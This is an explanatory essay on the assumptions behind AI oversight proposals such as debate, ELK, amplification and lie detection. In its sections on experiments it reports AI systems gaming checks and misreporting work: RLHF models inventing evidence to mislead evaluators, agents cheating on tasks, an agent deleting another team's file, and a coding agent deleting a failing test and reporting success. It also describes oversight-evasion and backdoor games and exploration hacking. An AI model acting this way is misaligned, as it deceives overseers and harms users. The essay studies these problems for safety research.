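# What AI alignment proposals assume about the structure of the world

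## What it means for an alignment proposal to assume something about the world

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend and report honestly on what they have done. Much of the training of today's systems relies on feedback. A person, or a weaker AI standing in for one, scores the system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what scored well. This works as long as the scorer, called the *overseer*, can tell a good answer from a bad one.

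*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the overseer cannot check the AI's work. An AI company sends a research question to an AI in a sealed datacentre. The AI works for twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, which would have taken people one to two weeks. The overseer can read the paper, but she has no time to redo the work behind it, and she may never notice if the AI misreported an experiment. Training still rewards whatever she approves. Her approval mostly matches the truth when she can check an answer, but when she can't, training pushes the AI towards answers that look right to her, including some that are wrong.

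### Five proposals

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that the overseer cannot evaluate unaided. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats, refers to systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises two schemes from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which split a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and then recombine the results. The survey of safety methods in *Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

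*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has two AIs argue before a judge (the overseer in another role) and rewards the winner. The debaters usually do not argue every point. They pick one disputed subclaim, then a disputed part of that, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves but is still evidence about which player is stronger. On this view, a debater with a false claim should lose because its opponent will steer the debate towards the claim's weak spot.

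*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from a model that has information its overseer cannot observe. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans end with a fake on the pedestal or a doctored camera, so the picture looks fine. A model that predicts that picture correctly must in some sense have inferred that there was tampering. The problem is to train a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions, to disclose the tampering.

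The researcher John Wentworth has developed the *natural abstractions* hypothesis, which concerns an AI's *ontology*, the concepts it uses to represent the world. As Nate Soares describes it in a critical survey of alignment plans, Wentworth guesses that objective facts about the world determine which concepts are useful, so people who understood those facts could make sense of even an alien mind. If so, an overseer could look for the AI's concept of a diamond and expect to find one much like her own. Soares doubts the guess, though he thinks it addresses the real problem, and he warns that he may be misrepresenting the plans he discusses.

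In *consistency-based lie detection*, the overseer asks the AI many related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be true. Another version ignores the answers and uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to search for a signal that behaves as truth does, for example by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. Both versions rely on the idea that true statements are automatically consistent with one another, whereas a liar has to work to keep false ones consistent.

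### A test for assumptions about the world

Each of these proposals relies on a *world-structure assumption*, a regularity in the questions, the evidence or the environment that the proposal needs and that its designers cannot bring about by training.

A proposal assumes a regularity in the world if it would fail without that regularity even with perfect training and an unbiased judge. Perfect training finds the behaviour that scores best under the proposal's rules and, if several tie, the one the designers wanted. The test removes the judge's biases separately because they would survive perfect training. It keeps the judge's limits on time and skill because an overseer without them could check everything and would have no problem to solve.

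Buhl and colleagues come close to running this test on debate. They imagine a computation, M, that builds every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. M would take far too much computation to run, and debate training succeeds if it reaches M's answers with far less. They are not certain that M's answers would be true, because some truths may be knowable only through heuristics that a mind picks up from many examples. Their example is research taste. A good researcher may be right about which project will succeed without having a chain of steps that shows it. Training can't produce an argument that doesn't exist, so debate relies on the world-structure assumption that true answers have such arguments.

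An assumption about the *learner*, by contrast, concerns which of several solutions training finds. Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. An honest reporter would do well on them, but so would a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would. The two behave identically on the training data, so they score the same, and which one training produces depends on the tendencies of the training algorithm. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since generalised this, proving in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The worry is serious, but assuming perfect training removes it.

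A proposal can make assumptions about *training*, such as that it finds the best-scoring behaviour. This might fail if an AI avoids trying certain good counterarguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Soares's main complaint about ELK plans also concerns training. He expects an AI to make its largest gains outside gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network), much as people owe many of their abilities to culture rather than genes. He thinks a reporter that had kept up with the AI until then would stop understanding it.

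*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that evaluators usually have beliefs about the likely answer before they judge, and they may favour whatever agrees with them. Tyre (2022), in *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, illustrates the consequence with a market where shoppers expect three times as much pleasure from each lollipop as they will get. Competition still drives the price down to the cost of production, so the market is efficient, but it makes more lollipops than anyone has reason to want. Skilled debaters before a biased judge are efficient in the same way, because they become good at exploiting the bias, a problem that an unbiased judge would remove.

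Some assumptions are only partly about the world. Tyre takes debate to depend on the claim that, as debaters get better at arguing, their best strategy approaches valid argument for true conclusions. He doubts this because of how public discussion goes. The simple case for a minimum wage takes a few sentences, while the reply, which Tyre thinks is correct, might need a slim textbook on supply and demand. Part of the problem is that people like short ideas that suit their psychology, which a better judge might resist. But the reply is long because of the economics, and even a fair-minded judge cannot read the textbook in an hour. The claim therefore assumes something about the world, that true conclusions have defences short enough for a limited judge to follow, and something about the judge, that she will prefer a sound defence once she has followed it.

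### Why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable

Christiano and colleagues would like to avoid such assumptions. One could protect the diamond by adding cameras that watch each other, but they call the success of that approach "at best an empirical contingency", and they want training strategies that work even in the worst case. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails, which must be possible but need not be likely. This is a good way to expose hidden assumptions, but it cannot remove all of them.

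An overseer judges an AI's answer from a record, such as a transcript, a camera feed, or a set of replies under questioning. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same record but the answer is true in one and false in the other, any rule based only on the record gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. A proposal that uses such a rule assumes that the world in which the rule is wrong does not occur, or seldom does.

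Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot score answers about sunshine against the truth. The AI can still make a good guess, because sunshine affects the readings. If sunshine had no connection with anything the instruments measure, no way of interpreting the readings would help the AI answer questions about it.

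David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), made the same point about inference in general. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has received a letter from him. A traveller who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. Both assume a connection between the fact they know and the fact they infer: "Were there nothing to bind them together, the inference would be entirely precarious."

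The overseer cannot avoid this by relying on the learner alone. If she trains the AI to be honest on questions she can check and trusts the habit to carry over to the rest, she is also making an inference, from checked cases to unchecked ones, and Hume's better-known argument applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents that argument as a dilemma. Reasoning from past cases to new ones assumes that the new ones resemble the old. We cannot prove this resemblance by logic, because nature could change course without contradiction, or by experience, because any argument from experience already assumes it.

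The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the mathematician and physicist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, show that no way of extrapolating from observations beats guessing if all the functions that fit those observations are equally likely. Suppose an overseer has ten yes-or-no questions and has checked the answers to seven. Eight answer keys (2³) fit what she has seen, and for each of the three remaining questions, four of those keys have "yes" and four have "no". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible values for each and m inputs observed, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and each value occurs at any given unobserved input in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

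*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories. Whatever method she uses, she makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. Averaged over the eight histories, a method that predicts a run of tasty days will continue does no better than one that predicts it will end.

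People often read more into this than is there. The equal weighting of all possibilities is a device of the proof, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems recommend it as a description of reality. What he draws from them is that performance depends on fit. In the version for search problems, an algorithm's expected score is a sum over all possible problems f:

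Σ P(f) × (the algorithm's score on f)

The term P(f), the probability of meeting problem f, contains everything relevant about the world and nothing about the algorithm, whose performance enters separately as its score on f. The total is high only if the algorithm scores well on the problems that are likely to come up. Wolpert adds that an uneven distribution of real problems is not enough to justify an algorithm, since it could just as well favour the wrong one.

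Sterkenburg and Grünwald are more skeptical of the equal weighting, which in their view amounts to assuming a universe where learning is impossible. They keep a weaker result that doesn't need it: for any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This weaker result is enough for oversight, because a fixed rule for approving answers reaches its verdicts from checkable evidence alone and so fails in some worlds. The result does not show that those worlds are likely, or that ours is one of them.

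Alignment proposals also need not all rely on a single general principle about the orderliness of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism that Hume wrongly inferred "there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs" from "every inductive inference needs some assumption". If Sober is right, debate can depend on one local regularity and lie detection on another, and evidence against the first may not count against the second. Justifying each local assumption still takes a further induction with its own assumptions, which replaces Hume's circle with an endless regress, but the assumptions become specific enough to investigate.

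The overseer is worse off than Hume's traveller, because nobody left the watch on the island to mislead him, whereas her evidence comes partly from the AI she supervises, and training rewards that AI for evidence she likes. A link between evidence and truth that holds in ordinary cases may fail when a capable system searches for exceptions, so the regularities in the table have to hold during such a search too. The entries about a network's internals are mixtures in the sense above, since they concern both the learner and the world it learned from.

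| Assumption | Proposals that use it |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer takes less skill or effort than producing it. | Scalable oversight in general, including debate and recursive reward modelling |
| Hard questions break into parts that people can judge, and the parts settle the whole. | Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, debate |
| Between equally able debaters, the one with the true claim has the easier task. | Debate |
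| When a long argument is wrong, a debater with realistic computing power can find the faulty step. | Debate in its original forms |
| The arguments that matter are stable: their conclusions survive small errors in the subclaims. | Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 variant in which one AI offers subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities |
| What an AI knows has a translation into concepts that people use. | ELK |
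| Truth has the same internal signature in a network on easy and hard questions and across topics. | ELK and lie detection by means of probes |
| False stories are harder to keep consistent than true ones. | Consistency-based lie detection |
| The world divides into the same concepts for every capable learner. | Natural abstractions, and ELK approaches that build on them |

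## Checking an answer is easier than producing it

Scalable oversight assumes that an overseer can check an AI's answer with less skill or effort than the AI needed to produce it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the idea from the theory of computation: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one."

This assumption is stronger than it sounds because the overseer is less capable than the AI. If they were equally capable, any reduction in effort would help her. As it is, checking has to be easier by enough to make up for the difference in ability. A task can be ten times easier to check than to do and still be too hard for her to check.

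### Three versions of the claim

*Recognition* means that the overseer can tell in the time she has whether an answer is correct, with the help of whatever the AI offers in support of it. Any training that simply rewards approved answers requires this ability.

*Flaw-checking* requires less of her. When someone describes a flaw in an answer, she can confirm it if it's real and dismiss it if it isn't. Someone else, usually another AI, has to find the flaw. Debate and other methods that use AI critics need this version.

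*Comparison* means that she picks the better of two answers more often than chance. Much ordinary training on human feedback uses only this ability, because raters choose between pairs of outputs. She may pick the better of two bad answers without noticing that both are bad.

Recognition is the most demanding, since approving an answer amounts to saying that it has no serious flaw anywhere. How good she has to be at it depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose the AI's answers are right with probability p, and she approves all the right ones and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then the share of approved answers that are right is

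p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a reviewer approves every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the AI is right half the time, about 95% of the answers she approves are right. If the AI is right once in a hundred attempts, the figure drops to about 17%, even though she is just as careful.

### What P and NP contribute

Finding out whether some of the numbers 8, 15, 27, 38, 44 and 61 add up to 111 may require trying all 64 possible selections. Confirming that 8, 15, 27 and 61 add up to 111 takes only three additions. With sixty numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ selections, but checking one of them still takes at most 59 additions.

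Computer scientists describe the difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial (roughly, a fixed power) of the input's length. It is in NP if a polynomial-time algorithm can check proofs that the answer is yes. Every input whose answer is yes must have a proof of at most polynomial length that the algorithm accepts, and no other input may have one. In the example, the proof is the selection 8, 15, 27, 61. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method of solution.

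The conjecture that P ≠ NP gives this assumption only limited support, because NP contains, by definition, only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, some of these problems are hard to solve, but we can't infer from it how many of the questions that matter are easy to check. In the sums example, if the target is 112 instead of 111, no selection works, but no single selection can prove this, and in a large case the evidence might be as long as the search. Overseers' questions often present the same difficulty. If code contains a backdoor, there is a short proof that it does, but if it contains none, there may be no short proof of that.

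### The case for relying on the gap

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues mostly from everyday examples that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can judge their staff's work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do.

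Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than a thousand hours, while its four reviews take three hours each, or twelve in total. In an experiment, separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Leike calls this incredibly high for a hundredth of the effort, but agreement is a weak measure of accuracy. If committees accept a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²), and two with the same prejudices could agree on all of them.

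Leike needs evaluation to be easier than production only for alignment research, which he wants AI to produce and people to evaluate. He argues that if such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else of the solution. That consequence would be bad, but its badness isn't evidence that evaluation is easier.

He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If an overseer is afraid to run code before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

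*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) describes how the gap between solving and checking varies by task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He says ease of verification depends on five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

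Wei adds that people can widen the gap between checking and producing an answer by preparing. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests replaces a tedious reading of code. To that extent, designers can create the gap rather than hope it already exists. But someone must already have the answer to write an answer key, and tests catch only the failures that someone thought of. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson can see only that the photos load, not whether the site leaks passwords.

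### Wentworth's objection and the replies

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (John Wentworth, 2022) describes a task where checking an answer is harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several people who replied to Wentworth pointed out that an overseer who can't follow a program can reject it and ask for a proof, or for a program that obviously halts. Another commenter offered semiprimes, the products of two primes, as a better example. They are easy to make by multiplication and hard to recognise, but the same reply applies, because the maker can hand over the two primes along with the product. Similarly, Leike would have evaluators reject code that relied on an AI's unexplained hunch that some number is prime, even if the hunch were correct and they had to use something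 slower instead.

This answers the halting example, I would not say the worry behind it.

 

Sending work back helps only when the overseer knows she hasn't understood it. The dangerous case is work she believes she has checked. Someone who wants to deceive her can put all their effort into one part of the work, while she has to spread hers across all of it.

One defender of the gap conceded this, but argued that although it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, it is quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, and AIs can do the searching. As evidence, the commenter cited entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious C code, saying that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Others objected that an overseer who fixes every reported flaw still can't tell when none are left, and that no short demonstration shows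 that a plan contains no hidden message. If a critic reports no flaws, that is evidence that none exist only to the extent that the critic searched thoroughly and reported honestly.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) extends the objection to everyday purchases. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find that it was worse than it could have been at a price he would gladly have paid. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He also couldn't check a claim that a certain fridge best serves his long-term values, because he can't say precisely what those are. A commenter replied that a hard computation is a different sort of difficulty, because one can at least describe a slow procedure for it, while nobody can describe any procedure for choosing the best fridge.

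Another reply was that a shopper only needs a fridge that is worth more to her than the effort of choosing it, not the best one. This is a fair point about shopping, but it applies less well to AI training, which repeatedly rewards a system for whatever the overseer notices and leaves it free to neglect the rest.

### Experiments on people and models

Early evidence favoured flaw-checking. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also tested whether a model could detect flaws that it did not report. They had it generate several answers and chose the best in two ways, by the model's own score for each answer and by the severity of the flaw that its critique named. If the scores pick out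 much better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out. Leike, reviewing the result, found the difference surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink as models grew. The method also made the critiques look somewhat better than they were, because a human checked that they were valid.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested recognition under pressure. The team applied RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed after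 the training, but the verdicts did:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

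An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than tossing a coin. Without being told to mislead, the models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tend to try. The models were weak by today's standards, the time limits were tight, and the evaluators had no AI critic to help them. With unlimited time, people could answer the same questions well enough to supply the answer key. So the experiment shows that people fail to recognize correct answers when they have too few resources, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to address.

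Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight, and gave every model a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. With ratings E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

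so a Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on a public leaderboard. The height of the two lines shows which role has the advantage at equal ability, and their slopes show how much each role gains from being smarter.

In one game, a model called Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and another, the Guard, inspects the code. The Guard starts with the advantage, since even the strongest Houdinis hardly won more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But Houdini's performance improved faster with general capability than the Guard's did, so this advantage shrinks as both models improve. Houdini improved because more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

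Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each model, once trusted, supervises a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% in the backdoor game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These percentages deserve little weight, because they are extrapolated from lines fitted to the results of models prompted to play a villain. The more useful result is that a checker's advantage at equal ability can disappear when the abilities differ.

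### With and without a formal checker

Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so persuasive writing cannot hide a gap. Human readers can miss gaps. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to about 15,000 pages. In the early 1980s, specialists relying on colleagues who had no wish to deceive them announced that it was complete. But one part, the quasithin case, had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

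As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is meant to capture. Even when a computer checks the proof, someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but that is far less to read than a long proof.

Other tasks allow reliable spot checks. To test whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, one can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C passes at most half the time, so it survives five independent tests at most once in 32. Spot checks are much less reliable for a conference schedule, an example that Zhang and colleagues use. An organiser who checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random is guaranteed only a 1/J chance of exposing a conflict, or half a percent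 with 200 requirements and one conflict. The methods differ in reliability because one wrong entry in C makes half of all the random tests fail, while a conflict in the schedule may show up in only one place. Whether a few checks are enough therefore depends on how far errors spread, which is a fact about the task.

More checks also give a tired person more chances to make a mistake. If she carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and a claim is rejected if it fails any check, a true claim passes ten checks only about 60% of the time. An AI verifier might do better, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another on difficult science and general-knowledge problems, and the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

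Most tasks that people give to AI agents have neither a proof checker nor a reliable spot check, and agents can satisfy whatever check there is without doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store and did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

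All the models faced the same scenarios, so the spread in cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% reflects differences between the models. The tasks leave room to cheat, and a model's training affects whether it does. But low rates are reassuring only to the extent that the detection is good. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Questioning the models is no substitute for detection. All five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and when questioned afterwards they called this wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

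The same thing happens outside tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the set. A user who read the summary would probably approve the work, but could confirm the deletion in a minute if told about it. The case therefore counts against recognition and in favour of flaw-checking.

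### What breaks if the assumption is false

When reviewers can't tell which answers are right, training still increases reward, but it selects for answers that look right. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected to having AI do alignment research because rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Leike describes the same problem in the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers would need a laboratory to find out what a product contains, and many products lack the ingredients or benefits their makers claim.

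Checking for flaws can make oversight work where it would otherwise fail, provided that something finds the flaws and the overseer can tell real ones from invented ones. If she can't, training rewards an AI critic for objections that sound good, and adding critics only gives her more objections that could mislead her. Training on her comparisons alone remains useful until she can no longer tell which of two answers is better, after which her choices reward style.

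More training does not fix any of this, because training selects for whatever she approves. In the formula for the share of approved answers that are right, more training can raise f, the fraction of wrong answers she approves, while leaving p unchanged. Wen and colleagues measured something close to this.

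## Hard questions break into parts that people can judge

An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge small pieces of it. *Factored cognition* is the idea that difficult thinking can be split into small tasks for separate workers, none of whom needs to see the whole. Using it for oversight requires the strong assumption that anything a capable AI can know can be supported by an argument, possibly an enormous one, in which a person can judge every step.

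### How amplification works

*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, relies on this idea most directly. A person, H, answers a question with help from an AI model, X. H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes an answer to the original question. X then learns to predict H's final answer from the question alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because X learns by copying H's answers.

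At first X's replies are useless, and H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. As long as H and X together do better than X alone, X has something to learn. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies.

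Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where it would take ten years to find out how a design performs. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, and the question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. H still has to decide how to weigh convenience against money, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns these value judgements along with the facts.

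If training went perfectly, X would answer questions the way a tree of people would. The H at the top would pass subquestions to copies of H, who would pass parts of them to further copies, until the questions were easy enough to answer directly. Researchers call this idealised tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". If each copy asks ten subquestions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains 1,111,111 copies of H. Nobody builds this tree, but X has to reproduce its answers by whatever method it learns. Each round of training adds roughly one level to the tree that X imitates.

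Christiano and colleagues state their key assumption more modestly: a person can coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one copy. The gain can be as small as 10%, and human organisations manage that despite office politics and conflicting aims. But a gain in every round does not guarantee a large gain overall. If the first round improves X by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement stays below 22%. To supervise an AI on everything it knows, the tree has to keep improving until it matches the AI's knowledge, and that requires the strong assumption.

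### Existence, search and error

People often treat three claims about the argument behind an answer as one: that the argument exists, that the AI can find it, and that errors do not build up over its steps.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives an example that helps separate the first two. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A standard test shows that it isn't prime, so an AI can know that it has smaller prime factors. The most direct argument for this would name the factors, and anyone could check it by multiplying them. That argument exists, but nobody has found it. Another argument is available, which is a proof that the test is reliable.

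An AI may not always have such a substitute. Experts can keep their own reasoning short because they use concepts that laypeople lack. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write, in a reasonable time, a supporting argument that a layperson could check step by step.

Even a complete argument from an AI may be unreliable if it is long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, and its conclusion depends on all of them. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 steps, it is about one in 22,000. For a 90% chance that all 1,000 steps are correct, each step could have only about a one in 9,500 chance of error. Arguments are less fragile when several independent lines of evidence support the conclusion, since it can still hold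 if one of them fails.

Repetition can reduce the errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, have a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

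For steps that are right 99.9% of the time, the formula gives these chances of getting through a whole task without an error:

| Lead required | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no repetition) | 37% | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 votes | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so even very long tasks need few votes per step. But voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%.

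Voting also fails when the errors are shared. Suppose a model always gets 999 steps in 1,000 right and always gets the other one wrong. Its average reliability is still 99.9%. But every vote on the bad step is for the same wrong answer, so the chance of getting 1,000 randomly chosen steps all right stays at 37% however many votes there are. The idealised tree is very vulnerable to this problem because all its members are copies of one person. If H misunderstands interest rates, so does every copy that estimates a cost.

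### Knowledge that comes from examples

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or calculation. The other is to learn from data and generalise. For example, a doctor who has seen thousands of moles can tell that a particular one is dangerous. She may be able to cite its colour and edge as reasons, but someone who used only those two criteria would judge moles less accurately than she does. Amplification handles step-by-step reasoning much more naturally than knowledge learned from data.

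Early experiments on debate mostly avoided questions that debaters could answer only from observation. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles and looked for ones that the debaters could answer from understanding. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could easily explain why. The team did not expect debate to work when a debater had only empirical evidence to offer.

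Paul Christiano has described a harder case than the slinky, which a judge can at least watch on video. In his case, a model has read a lot of text in a language that no overseer speaks and has learned to translate it. Suppose the model translates a word as "grudging", and the overseer asks why it did not choose "reluctant". The evidence might be slight differences in how the word is used across thousands of sentences, none of them decisive. H could give each sentence to a different copy of X, but each copy would have to understand the rest of its sentence, which raises the same question about other words.

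One defence of the strong assumption is that everything the model learned is an inference from its data. The argument for "grudging" would then consist of all the text and a rule for drawing conclusions from it. A person could judge each step, much as a scholar deciphering an ancient script works with word counts and tables of endings. But the argument might be as long as the training data, and it would depend on a starting view of which meanings are likely that has never been written down. I find it more convincing that such an argument exists than that anyone could find it.

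If H and the copies translate less well than X can by itself, amplification makes X worse, because it rewards X for matching their answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that X may learn to treat a problem as a whole instead of following H's steps, but X is still rewarded for reaching the same answer. If the overseer instead rewards the translation that sounds best, a fluent mistranslation earns as much reward as an accurate translation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that for many important decisions, overseers need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or a reason to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each case. The second option raises the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when it has no argument to give.

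### Experiments with people and models

The first tests of amplification used five small algorithmic tasks. In one, X had to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can find its position after 16 and then ask where another 16 would take it. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each question depends on several answers from the level below. A hand-written program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

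In the late 2010s, Ought, the research non-profit that introduced the term "factored cognition", began experiments in which each participant had a short time to work on one piece of a larger problem. These experiments test the assumption more directly because they can show how much worse people do when they don't see the whole problem.

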